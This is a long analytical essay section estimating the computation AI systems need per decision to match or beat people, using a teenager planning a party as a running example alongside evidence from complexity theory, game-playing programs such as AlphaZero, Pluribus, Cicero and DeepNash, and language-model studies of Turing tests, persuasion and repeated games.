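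A thousand robots in a thousand schools face 100,000 such choices. That is enough data to detect a difference of less than one percentage point between the two methods, or to compare them separately for different kinds of guest. Five yes-or-no facts divide guests into 32 kinds, so 100,000 choices provide about 1,560 trials of each method for every kind. Counting the results takes on the order of 100,000 additions, and afterwards each robot uses the method that worked better for each kind of guest.

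Carl can't make up for the missing trials by thinking harder. Thinking all afternoon may help him use what he knows about people, but it adds no results to the 100 he has. To the extent that good party decisions depend on small statistical differences like this one, the 10^22 operations are irrelevant.

The advantage is modest, though, because always using the better method gives 55 successes in 100 instead of 50. To "greatly outperform" Carl, the robots must find many such improvements that add up. Carl will also discover the big effects himself. If public invitations worked 80% of the time, he would need only 36 trials of each method to find out, and he would finish them before the end of his third year. Pooling also soon becomes impractical, because each further yes-or-no fact doubles the number of robots needed. The robots' results may not apply to Carl either, since people may respond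 differently to a robot's invitation than to a classmate's.

### What Carl has already learned

Carl's training also includes much more than four years of high school. He has been making and losing friends since he was a small child. He was born with dispositions that natural selection had tested on his ancestors, so he didn't have to learn from scratch that people resent being left out. He grew up with stories and manners that earlier generations had found useful.

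The reply is wrong to treat Carl as an isolated learner who has seen only his own episodes, because he also hears about other people's through gossip. If he hears how 20 invitations turned out each week, for 40 school weeks a year, that makes 3,200 in four years, slightly more than the test above requires. These reports are not as good as the robots' records, since people pass on the disasters and forget the dull successes.

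The inherited part's contribution is hard to estimate. Some people compare it to a learning algorithm that evolution trained over millions of lifetimes. Byrnes mostly rejects this comparison in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. He thinks the brain has some finely adjusted structure, but perhaps no more than a small team of programmers could work out by trial and error.

Byrnes also observes that brains and current AI systems divide their computation very differently between learning and doing. He puts the ratio of training to running compute at 20 for an engineer, and Karnofsky puts it at several hundred million for AI systems like today's language models. By these figures, the ratio is about seven orders of magnitude lower for brains, and Byrnes says he has no great explanation for the difference.

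The researcher Carl Shulman has suggested that human brains are large partly because human lives are short. By the rules that AI developers use to match the amount of training data to a model's size, a network as large as the brain should learn for millions of years. Early humans died of other causes long before that, so evolution produced large brains with little training. If this is right, it greatly strengthens the reply, because developers can train a smaller network for longer and get similar performance with less computation per decision. Researchers have measured this tradeoff in board games.

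Byrnes thinks this is probably partly true, but is somewhat sceptical that it is most of the explanation. He doubts that the brain's memory is large enough for it to work, and thinks the cortex learns too differently from language models for the same rules to apply. He also finds it hard to reconcile with evidence that people's skills level off. If teenagers stop getting better at socialising at parties after a few years, for example, more years of practice would not help them.

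### Problems that stay hard after training

The robots' policy might also take a lot of computation to run, no matter how long they trained. Complexity theory, which studies how the computation needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, gives some reason to take this possibility seriously.

Its standard model of a decision problem is the Markov decision process, in which an agent moves from one situation to another, its actions affect which situation is likely to come next, and some situations bring rewards. If the agent always sees the whole situation, programs can find the best policy in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Carl doesn't see the whole situation, because he doesn't know what Bob thinks of him or who is secretly angry with whom.

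Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that this harder case, planning over a limited number of steps with hidden information, is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the set of problems that a program can solve with memory that grows polynomially in the size of the input, and the PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of these. Almost all computer scientists expect them to take more than polynomial time, though nobody has proved it.

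Another result in the same work is that, even with unlimited computation in advance, a programmer most likely can't make it possible to run an optimal policy for every such problem using only polynomial time and memory at the moment of decision. A giant lookup table would need too much memory. So training can't always turn a hard decision into an easy one.

Planning is harder still for a group whose members each see something different. Suppose Carl and two co-hosts are in different rooms during the party and can't tell each other what they have noticed. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* proves that the general problem is NEXP-complete for two or more cooperating agents planning over a limited number of steps. NEXP contains the problems whose proposed solutions a program can check in exponential time, meaning time that may double with each small increase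 in the problem's size. No polynomial-time method exists for the general problem, and this result doesn't depend on any unproven assumption.

These worst-case results show that some problems of this form are very hard, but a party need not be one of them. Goldman and Zilberstein, in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, found that classes of group problems with more structure range in difficulty from NEXP down to polynomial time. One assumption that makes these problems easier is that one agent's actions don't affect what happens to another. This is seldom true at a party, but a party may have other useful structure.

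The theorems also describe how difficulty grows as problems get larger, whereas a high school has a fixed size. The number of possible guest lists grows exponentially with the number of people who could be invited, but for 20 people it is about a million (2^20), and a laptop can check them all in a moment. Hastings's argument also doesn't require Carl to decide optimally, only about as well as his rivals. An approximate method can be good enough for that even when the exact answer is infeasible to compute.

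When a problem is hard, even a much larger budget of operations may help only a little. Suppose the best method takes 2^n operations when n yes-or-no facts are hidden. Then 10^15 operations are enough for about 50 hidden facts, and 10^22 are enough for 73. With ten million times as much computation, Carl can handle 23 more unknowns about his guests, or only 12 to 15 more on the corrected count of his brain's operations. If choosing guests really is this hard, neither Carl nor the robot solves the problem exactly, and both depend on shortcuts. The theorems give no reason to think that Carl's shortcuts need 10^15 operations.

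### How much of the situation a choice uses

Psychologists have tried to measure one kind of shortcut, which is to ignore part of the situation. Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, define the complexity of a policy as the amount of information about the situation that affects the choice. If P(s) is the probability of situation s, π(a|s) is the probability of action a in that situation, and P(a) is the overall probability of the action, the complexity is

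I(S;A) = Σ P(s) Σ π(a|s) log₂ [π(a|s) / P(a)]

Suppose half of the possible guests are friendly. If Carl invites everybody, his choices don't depend on the guest, so the complexity of his policy is 0 bits. If he invites only the friendly guests, and all of them, the complexity is 1 bit. If he invites 90% of the friendly guests and 10% of the others, it is about 0.53 bits. Policy compression means accepting a somewhat lower reward to use a policy with fewer bits.

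Lai and Gershman tested whether people do this by having 200 people learn online which of three keys to press for each of three pictures. In one task, one key was correct for all the pictures, and two of the pictures also had another key that was just as good. People preferred the shared key, although its only advantage was a simpler policy. In another task, they had either two seconds or one second to answer. With one second, they used less information about the picture, earned less, and more often pressed the key that was right for most pictures. Across the tasks, people with more complex policies took longer to respond.

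By analogy, a Carl in a hurry would invite the people he usually invites, and a Carl with more time would pay more attention to what is particular about Bob. This gives Hastings some support, because it suggests that time improves a choice by letting more of the situation influence it. But the experiment compared one second with two, so it is weak evidence about whether the fifth hour of an afternoon is useful. Liu, Gershman and Bari (2025) found that people's choices were best fit by a mental cost that grows as the square of policy complexity, so using twice as many bits feels four times as costly. That would explain why people stop well short of the best possible policy.

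A policy that uses few bits can still take a lot of computation, just as testing whether a long number is prime can take many operations. Carl might simulate 10^13 evenings before he answers yes or no about Bob. Lai and Gershman distinguish the number of bits in a policy from the amount of data needed to learn it and from the number of operations needed to carry it out.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) explains why the usual measure of information misses this. That measure assumes an observer with unlimited computation, who loses nothing when a fact is buried in a mass of data. A pseudorandom number generator, for example, turns a short starting number into a long string of digits. By the usual measure, the string contains no more information than the starting number, but it looks completely random to anyone without enough computation to work backwards. Similarly, a year of conversations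 may contain everything Carl needs to know about Bob, but extracting it may take most of the computation involved in learning about him.

The yes-or-no question also leaves out the work of thinking of options, so a program that only has to answer it has an easier job than Carl. He might invite Bob only for the first hour, or ask a friend to keep an eye on him. Liu and Gershman (2025), in *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces*, note that people usually consider only a few of the many things they could do. Working out the best few to consider would take too much computation, so people tend to think first of actions that are good in most situations.

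### When Bob is unusual

A policy learned in a thousand other schools works well when Bob resembles the guests in those schools, but he may be a new kind of guest. For example, he may be quiet and have few friends, which counts against him in the robots' records, but be the only person who can calm the host's brother. The table or rule will reject him, and more data from ordinary guests won't correct the mistake, though Carl might notice it if he imagined the evening.

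Wu and Sims (2026), in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, studied a simple version of the problem using simulated agents that learned to cross small grids containing holes or a cliff. Each agent received a penalty for every bit of information its policy used. The dangers moved after every 100 attempts, and each agent went through 20 layouts. When the layout changed, performance dropped less for agents with a strong penalty than for those with a weak one, whose policies fitted each layout closely. But the agents with a strong penalty did worse once they had had time to learn the new layout.

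If social life works similarly, the rule "be friendly and invite friendly people" will transfer to another school better than a finely tuned policy with 32 kinds of guest. The simple rule also takes less computation. But the robots' advantage was supposed to come from the fine tuning, which is the part most likely to fail in a new place. The grids had only a few dozen squares, so the experiment illustrates the tradeoff but doesn't show how large it would be in a school.

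### When rivals adapt

Other teenagers also respond to what Carl does. When programmers train an agent, they often treat the other agents as part of its environment. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, explains that this is correct as long as the others keep their behaviour fixed, but fails when they are learning too.

Suppose Carl wants to hold his party on a different night from his rival's, but she wants to hold hers on the same night and take his guests. According to records from other schools, rivals choose Friday 70% of the time. Carl's learned policy is to choose Saturday, and he succeeds 70% of the time until his rival notices. Then she moves to Saturday and his success rate falls to zero.

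He can learn a new policy, but then training is no longer a one-time cost. If training takes T operations, each use takes r, and the policy works for N decisions before rivals adapt, the average cost per decision is

T/N + r

The small training program for Carl's weighted rule took 2 million FLOP, and each use took 5. If the weights stay good for 1,000 guests, the average is 2,005 FLOP per guest. If he has to find new weights for every guest, it is 2,000,005, which is still trivial for a computer. But a policy that took 10^20 FLOP to train and lasted for 1,000 decisions would average 10^17 FLOP per decision, a hundred times the losing Carl's budget. The reply therefore depends on the assumption that what makes people popular changes slowly enough for each policy to last for many decisions.

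Carl could instead toss a coin each week, a policy his rival can't exploit because he succeeds half the time whatever she does. This is his part of a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium policy guarantees at least a certain average result against any opponent. Using it here takes one coin toss a week.

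With more players, the guarantee disappears. Suppose three hosts each choose Friday or Saturday, and a host's party succeeds only if nobody else chooses that night. If all three toss coins, they are in equilibrium and each succeeds a quarter of the time. But two of them can agree always to take different nights. The third, Carl, then shares a night with one of them whatever he chooses, so he never succeeds, while the other two can take turns sharing with him and each succeed half the time. Using 10^22 operations to make his choice instead of 10^15 would not help Carl, but reaching his own agreement with one of the other hosts could.

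More computation can even leave everybody worse off. Suppose two players who reason perfectly play the prisoner's dilemma a fixed number of times. Both cheat in the last round, because cheating can't be punished later. Both foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so they never cooperate. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by the economist Abraham Neyman showing that limited memory can change this. If each player is a simple machine whose number of internal states is less than exponential in the number of rounds, an equilibrium exists in which they cooperate in almost every round.

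## Game-playing programs: measured compute per move

In board and card games, researchers can count the operations a program uses for each move and compare its results with people's. Every strong program gives an upper bound on C_min, where the game is the environment E and the program's playing strength is the level p.

### Training and search in Hex

In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) describes about 200 programs trained on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 cells using AlphaZero, DeepMind's method for learning board games through self-play. An AlphaZero program has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning. Before each move, the program searches possible continuations and uses the network to evaluate the positions they lead to. During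 training, the network learns to predict the moves chosen by the search, which in turn improves later searches.

Training a program to play perfectly on the 9 × 9 board took less than three hours on one gaming graphics card. A network with 500,000 parameters (learned numbers) was large enough, and one pass through it takes about 500,000 FLOP. Searching 64 positions to choose a move therefore takes about 3 × 10^7 FLOP. At the corrected rate, a brain processes 3 × 10^7 synaptic events in less than a millionth of a second.

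Jones then varied the number of positions searched per move from 1 to 512. With ten times as much training, a program could play equally well while searching about 15 times fewer positions, such as 4 instead of 60, until it was searching only one. The smallest reduction in compute per decision that would refute Hastings on the corrected count is a factor of 5,000. At Jones's rate, that would take about 1,400 times as much training, though this is an extrapolation because Jones's range covers a factor of only 512. Jones's proposed explanation for the rate is that search has to improve the choice in one position, while training has to improve it in every position that might come up.

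Jones's other result is that ratings rose by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in training compute. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 400 means 91%. A program with twice its opponent's training compute therefore wins roughly two games in three. Since ten times the training compute has about the same effect as 15 times the search, doubling the search at play time should also win about two games in three.

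A much simpler contest, in which each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins, gives the same figure. A player with x draws beats a player with y draws with probability x/(x + y), which is the formula assumed earlier for Carl and his rival. Jones suggests that a Hex program may in effect have a pool of strategies whose size is proportional to its compute, though the match could be a coincidence.

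If high-school status works this way, a Carl with 10^15 operations would beat one with 5 × 10^18 about once in 5,000 contests, much as Hastings predicted. But the formula depends only on the ratio between the two amounts of computation, so it sets no minimum by itself. Jones's programs also all used the same method.

The pattern also stops when players can't improve any further. On every board, ratings levelled off at perfect play, and for any given network, the benefit of more search eventually levelled off too. If a modest calculation can find the best answer about Bob, both Carls will find it, and thinking longer won't give either an advantage.

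Hex has very simple rules, so Jones wanted to know whether other games behave the same way. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) reports that playing strength grows similarly with training compute in Connect Four and Pentago.

### Chess without search

Strong chess programs have traditionally examined huge numbers of possible sequences of moves before each move. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network could play without this search. They used Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position from 10 million games played by people on the website Lichess, which gave them 15.3 billion examples. They trained networks to predict these estimates, and the resulting program plays the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

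The largest network has 270 million parameters. Its input is a string of 79 symbols describing the position and one possible move, and processing a symbol takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so the compute per decision is

2 × 270 million × 79 × 30 ≈ 1.3 × 10^12 FLOP

Training takes about three times as much computation per example as using the network, because it also involves calculating how to adjust each parameter. Training went through the examples 2.67 times, so it took about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, or the computation needed for four billion moves.

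The network reached a rating of 2895 against people on Lichess in blitz, a fast form of chess. Someone with three minutes for a 40-move game has 4.5 seconds per move. At the corrected rate of 3 × 10^14 to 2 × 10^15 synaptic events a second, their brain processes about 10^15 to 8 × 10^15 events in that time, roughly 1,000 to 6,000 times the network's count. If we count only the extra 5% of brain activity toward the move, the ratio falls to between 50 and 320. The low end of Open Philanthropy's range for the whole brain gives a ratio of about 35. The network used less computation than the brain on all of these estimates, but how much less depends heavily on how one counts the brain's computation.

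Ruoss and colleagues call this grandmaster level, which is generous because the same network rated only 2299 against other programs on Lichess. It also had some help from search during play. When its top five moves all seemed almost certain to win, Stockfish checked them and chose one, because the network sometimes played aimless moves in won positions. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) prefer to say "master" for such networks. They point out that the ratings come from online blitz or from games against engines. They also note that nobody has tested these networks at classical time controls, where people can think for many minutes about a move, which matters for Carl because he has all afternoon.

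Ruoss and colleagues also measured how much search adds to a network's playing strength. They entered three versions each of AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project based on AlphaZero, in a tournament. One version chose a move with a single pass through the network, another judged the position after every legal move, and the third searched 400 simulated continuations.

| Program | Single pass | Every legal move | With search |
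|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Search adds 566 to 693 rating points over a single pass, enough for an expected score of 96% to 98%. This is good evidence for a limited version of Hastings's claim, namely that a player who stops almost immediately will usually lose to one with the same knowledge who thinks hundreds of times longer.

But a better-trained program can make up much of the difference. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a 191-million-parameter network, designed around how chess pieces move, on games that Leela had played against itself with search. With a single pass, the network rates 2374 and uses 7.6 billion FLOP per move. By their count, the 2024 network rates 2299 and uses 427 billion. (Their count for the older network is lower than 1.3 × 10^12 because it assumes 20 legal moves and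 apparently treats a multiplication and an addition as one operation.) When the new network evaluates every legal move, it reaches 2466, about the same as AlphaZero with search, although the two ratings come from different tournaments.

Further training has helped less. Miłosz and colleagues trained the same network to win games against itself without search. It solved slightly more chess puzzles, but its playing strength barely changed. A version trained only on puzzles improved most at puzzles but lost about 260 rating points in actual play. Similarly, training a party adviser on a test of social knowledge might not improve its invitations.

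The proposed minimum concerns total computation, so it doesn't matter whether a program searches as long as that total is low. Stockfish, which does search, rated 2940 against other programs on Lichess with 1.5 seconds per move on a six-core desktop processor. Such a processor can perform at most about 10^12 operations in that time. Chess engines can also beat people who have time to think, as IBM's Deep Blue did in its 1997 match against the reigning world champion.

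### Bluffing and negotiation

Hastings could dismiss the chess comparison because the brain did not evolve to play chess. Chess also lacks much of what makes Carl's problem hard, since both players see the whole board and neither can lie about it. Games with hidden information are a better comparison.

Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm presented Pluribus, a program for six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*. It learned a general strategy in 2019 by playing against copies of itself. According to *Let's Read*, an online commentary on the work, this took eight days on a 64-core server that would have cost about $144 to rent. TechSpot reported that Pluribus played on two ordinary server processors and took about 20 seconds per hand. At full speed the two processors can perform roughly 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s, so a hand took at most about 4 × 10^13 FLOP, a twenty-fifth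 of the losing Carl's budget. Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold'em* reports that it won 48 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand against professionals, a very high rate for poker.

Pluribus depended on search, looking a few moves ahead and considering five ways each player might continue from there. Carnegie Mellon University, where the two researchers worked, called the search method the main breakthrough. Brown said in a 2024 TED talk that letting a poker program search for 20 seconds helped as much as making its model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. If so, search is far harder to replace with training in poker than in Hex. Even so, the search fitted easily within the losing Carl's budget.

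Diplomacy adds negotiation. Seven players exchange private messages and agree on plans, then all move at once, and they can break their promises. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning* (2022) describes Meta's program Cicero. Cicero uses the board and the conversation to predict what each player will do, searches for a good plan, and uses a language model with 2.7 billion parameters to write messages that fit the plan. In 40 anonymous online games, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than once.

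Cicero's language model needs about 5.4 × 10^9 FLOP per word fragment. A message of 30 fragments takes 1.6 × 10^11 FLOP, and a thousand drafts would take only 1.6 × 10^14, not counting the planning. But Cicero is weaker evidence about social skill than its results suggest. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan and colleagues studied about two dozen games between Cicero and people, and concluded that it won through strategy and was still limited at persuasion and deception.

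Stratego is a war game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the other's flag. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepNash, a program that reached expert level without any search. It was trained by self-play to approximate a Nash equilibrium. During play it used its network and some simple rules that filtered out obvious mistakes. It won 42 of 50 ranked matches on the main online Stratego platform and reached third place. In one game it chased a strong piece with a weak one, as if the weak piece were the highest in the game, and the opponent lost a spy trying to capture it.

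DeepNash still ranked below the best human players. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that uses search and beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player ever, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. One of its networks predicts what the opponent's hidden pieces might be, and the program plays out its candidate moves against several such predictions before choosing. Training cost a few thousand dollars, while earlier efforts had cost millions. The training methods also differ from DeepNash's, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from search.

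The match is also relevant to the worry that rivals will adapt to a learned policy. Niemeijer had three weeks to find weaknesses and knew that Ataraxos would not adjust to him, yet he won only once. The comparison with Carl is limited, though, because a Stratego player has only one opponent and Carl has many rivals.

Other recent results are mixed on whether search is necessary. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) reports that a program that searches beat the top-ranked person 16–4 at Fog of War chess, where players see only part of the board. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program that relies on a learned policy in a war game with hidden armies and frequent feints. After seven days of training on four graphics cards, it beat the two strongest human players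 189–67 and 32–18. Its network has 15.35 million parameters and divides the largest board into about 66 tokens, so one pass takes about 2 × 10^9 FLOP. A brain can process 70,000 to 450,000 times that many synaptic events in a half-second turn, though the short time limit probably hurts people more than programs.

A program that computes more per move can still play worse. *A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong* (2026) compares small trained policies with a standard search in a card game. The search deals out the unseen cards at random, computes what to do for that deal, and repeats. It took one to two seconds per move, while a policy with 243,000 parameters took 0.0003 seconds. The trained policies still won 66% to 69% of games against it. The search treats each possible deal as if the player could tell which one was real, so it undervalues moves that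 are reasonable whatever the other players hold. Carl would make a similar mistake if he planned separately for a friendly Bob and a hostile Bob, but forgot that he wouldn't know which one was coming.

### From one game to a teenager's life

These programs play at or above expert human level, including in games that involve bluffing, with a small fraction of the brain's operations. This is strong evidence against the idea that outwitting people always takes about 10^18 operations. It is weaker evidence about decisions at a party, because the programs had fixed rules, a clear winner, and far more practice than Carl could get.

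AlphaZero's chess network learned from 44 million games. A person playing one game every ten minutes, without sleeping, would need more than 800 years to play that many. Sokota and colleagues say their approach suits problems for which somebody can build a fast and accurate simulator. Their Stratego simulator runs millions of steps a second, but nobody has a simulator that can predict what a real class of teenagers will do after a party. A thousand robots in a thousand schools, each holding one party a week, would also need more than 800 years to hold 44 million parties. Perhaps far fewer would be enough, but the game results don't show how many.

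The programs also avoid much of the work that Carl's brain does. A chess network receives an exact description of the board, and DeepNash receives a list of what each enemy piece could still be, while Carl has to work out which facts about Bob matter.

Each program also plays only one game. Sokota and colleagues used the same techniques for a smaller version of Stratego, the cooperative card game Hanabi and the Chinese card game *dou dizhu*, but built a separate AI for each. An agent with a thousand such policies could run only the one it needed, so it would not need a thousand times the compute per decision. But it would have to store them all and recognise which one applied, and many situations in a teenager's life fit no game that anyone has trained a program to play. A single agent that handles all these situations could need far more compute than any one policy.

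The chess experiments of Ruoss and colleagues included a more general program, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a language model trained to predict text. It rated 1755 against other programs on Lichess. Their smallest chess network rated 2054 with 9 million parameters, while Monroe and colleagues list GPT-3.5 at 175 billion. This suggests that a general agent may need a much larger network than a specialist for the same skill. But the language model had no special training in chess, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to generality.

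## Language models: social decisions at known compute

A language model can answer a question about Bob, which the programs that play poker and Stratego cannot do. Developers train such a model to predict the next token in enormous amounts of text, then train it further to follow instructions. A token is a word fragment, on average about three-quarters of an English word. Carl could describe his problem in a few paragraphs and get advice in seconds. Because the computation behind each token is easy to estimate, language models come closest to a direct test of Hastings's prediction that a Carl who uses 10^15 calculations on the invitation will lose.

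### What 10^15 operations buy

Like the chess networks, a language model performs about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token it reads or writes, but only its active parameters count, meaning the ones it uses for that token. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. Mistral Large 4, whose parameters anyone can download, consists largely of small networks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Mistral (2026) gives its size as 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 52 billion are active. The cost per token is

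2 × 52 billion ≈ 10^11 FLOP

The losing Carl's 10^15 operations are therefore enough for a language model to process about 10,000 tokens, or 7,500 words, the length of a long essay. The original 10^22 would be enough for about 100 billion tokens, or several hundred thousand books. The corrected count for Carl's afternoon would be enough for roughly 50 to 300 million tokens. Mistral charges $2.10 per million tokens written, so 10,000 tokens cost about 2 cents and 100 billion cost about $200,000.

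Carl himself could not come close to producing 50 million tokens in an afternoon. If he talked to himself for five hours at 150 words a minute, he would say 45,000 words, or about 60,000 tokens. Mistral Large 4 could write that much using 6 × 10^15 FLOP, which is six times the losing Carl's budget but 800 to 5,000 times less than his brain's corrected count.

The rule of 2 FLOP per active parameter leaves out some computation. A model also compares each token with the ones before it, which takes more computation as the text grows. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, each of which represents a token with 16,384 numbers. With 10,000 earlier tokens, the comparisons add about 10% to the computation for the next token, and with 100,000 they double it. The rule also excludes fetching parameters from memory, which often limits a computer's speed more than the arithmetic does. If a program writes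 several drafts and keeps the best, the total includes the computation for the rejected drafts.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose the sizes of their leading models, so any figure for the compute those models use to make a decision is a guess based on an assumed size.

### Passing for a teenager

In a Turing test, an interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) analysed 1,023 games of up to five minutes, played by 126 students and 158 online workers. They told the language models to play an introverted 19-year-old who likes internet culture, uses slang and never ends a sentence with a full stop. Interrogators judged Llama 3.1 405B to be the human in 56% of its games and GPT-4.5 in 73%, so they picked GPT-4.5 more often than the people it competed with.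 They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, in only 23% of its games, which suggests that they were not just guessing.

The models depended on good instructions. Without the 19-year-old persona, Llama's share fell to 38% and GPT-4.5's to 36%. The researchers had found the persona by trying five sets of instructions on seven models, so some of the social skill came from them. They think the source of the skill makes no real difference, because a developer could train the same manner into the model.

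*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) repeated the test in Finnish, where the researchers had expected imitation to be harder. Across 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times. The sample is small, but the result doesn't suggest that the models' success was limited to English.

These results are limited evidence about popularity, because passing for human doesn't require the skills that make a teenager popular. The test shows that a model can keep up its side of a casual chat without seeming odd, but Carl needs to do much more than that.

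### Persuading strangers

Persuasion is closer to what Carl's rivals do, because it has winners and losers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or a model for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in rating with the change after a non-political chat.

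| Persuaders | Number of people | Average shift towards the proposal | The models' lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a tournament of 1,154 online workers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The debaters who returned for coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

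The debaters had chosen the topics, had researched them for about eight hours and were competing for prizes of up to £1,000. In the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the models' average.

In the fourth experiment, canvassers and a model asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for years. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the model by 21.3 pence. Meta's program Cicero had done well at the game Diplomacy mainly through strategy. Its weakest skill was persuasion, at which general language models have since improved.

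Most of the models' advantage seems to come from writing fast. The debaters took 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models started in less than a second and wrote 294 words. Limiting the models to human length and speed made them exactly as persuasive as the coached debaters, and cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, whether or not the claims were true.

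The longer replies give Hastings a little support. They contained over five times as many words, so they took roughly five times as much computation to write, and they increased the models' effect by 4.2 points. But the extra computation was used to tell people more things, and the replies came too quickly to allow much deliberation. Carl can't use the same method to win over a classmate, because he can't answer every message with 294 words a second later.

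### Repeated games

The people in both kinds of conversation never had to deal with each other again. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had five models play 1,224 games of ten rounds each. In each round, players chose between two options and were given a record of the earlier rounds. GPT-4 earned 85% of the points available under ideal conditions, and Llama 2 70B earned 70%.

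The models did well in games that rewarded selfishness. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 never cooperated again with a partner who had cheated once, even if the partner cooperated in every later round. It was more likely to resume cooperating when the researchers told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes.

Language models did worse when players had to coordinate. In one game, two players earn points only by choosing the same activity, but one prefers football and the other ballet. People often settle this by taking turns. When GPT-4 played with a program that took turns, it kept choosing its own favourite, so their choices matched only half the time. It could correctly predict the program's next choice from the fifth round on, but it began taking turns only when the researchers asked it for a prediction before each move.

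The researchers then had 195 people play against GPT-4, with or without the prediction step. In the football and ballet game, people coordinated with GPT-4 more often and scored higher when it predicted first. In the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated with it slightly more often, but their scores did not change. They were also more likely to think they were playing a human when GPT-4 predicted first. Before its instructions were changed, GPT-4 never forgave the other player and always insisted on its preferred activity, behaviour that would probably lose a teenager friends.

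### The compute per exchange

The Turing tests and the repeated games both included models whose sizes are public, so their compute can be estimated by counting tokens. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) explained in the preprint of the games study that each model answered with a single token. Nearly all the compute therefore went into reading the rules and the record of play, about 500 tokens by the last round. In the Turing test, most of the tokens were in the instructions, which included a long list of recent news, and the messages were very short. The estimate for persuasion assumes 1,000 tokens for the instructions and the other person's messages. It also assumes a model the size of Mistral Large 4, because the companies have not disclosed the real sizes.

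| Exchange | Model | Tokens | FLOP | Synaptic events in a brain over the same time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One choice in a repeated game | Llama 2 70B | 500 | 7 × 10^13 | 6 × 10^15 to 4 × 10^16 (20 seconds, the most a player could take) |
| A conversation in the Turing test | Llama 3.1 405B | 1,800 | 1.5 × 10^15 | 7 × 10^16 to 5 × 10^17 |
| A conversation about a policy | Assumed size of 52 billion active parameters | 3,400 | 3.5 × 10^14 | 2 × 10^17 to 1.5 × 10^18 |

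These are rough figures, and the Turing test estimate is slightly above the losing Carl's limit. It would be several times higher if the computer reread the instructions before every message. It would be well below the limit if the computer saved the results of reading them and reused them for later conversations. (Mistral charges a tenth of the usual price for text that its computers have already processed.)

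The policy conversation stays within the limit of 10^15 FLOP for any model with fewer than about 150 billion active parameters. A model with a trillion active parameters would need about 7 × 10^15 FLOP, still 35 to 220 times less than the debater's whole brain. Because the winning models' sizes are undisclosed, it is uncertain whether they stayed within the limit, but they would have to be implausibly large to need as many operations as a brain.

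### Does longer reasoning help?

Some models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Each token they write uses compute, so researchers can vary the compute per decision by changing how long the same model reasons. Such reasoning has greatly improved results in mathematics and programming. If it improved social choices as much, a Carl limited to 10,000 tokens would be at a serious disadvantage to rivals with millions.

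Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, tested nine models on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want and feel. In the hardest of their three tests, models read stories in which some characters lie, then answer questions like where Anna thinks Ben thinks Carla thinks Dan thinks an object is. On this test, OpenAI's o3 scored 84% with the least reasoning and 69% with the most. On the two easier tests, the amount of reasoning made almost no difference.

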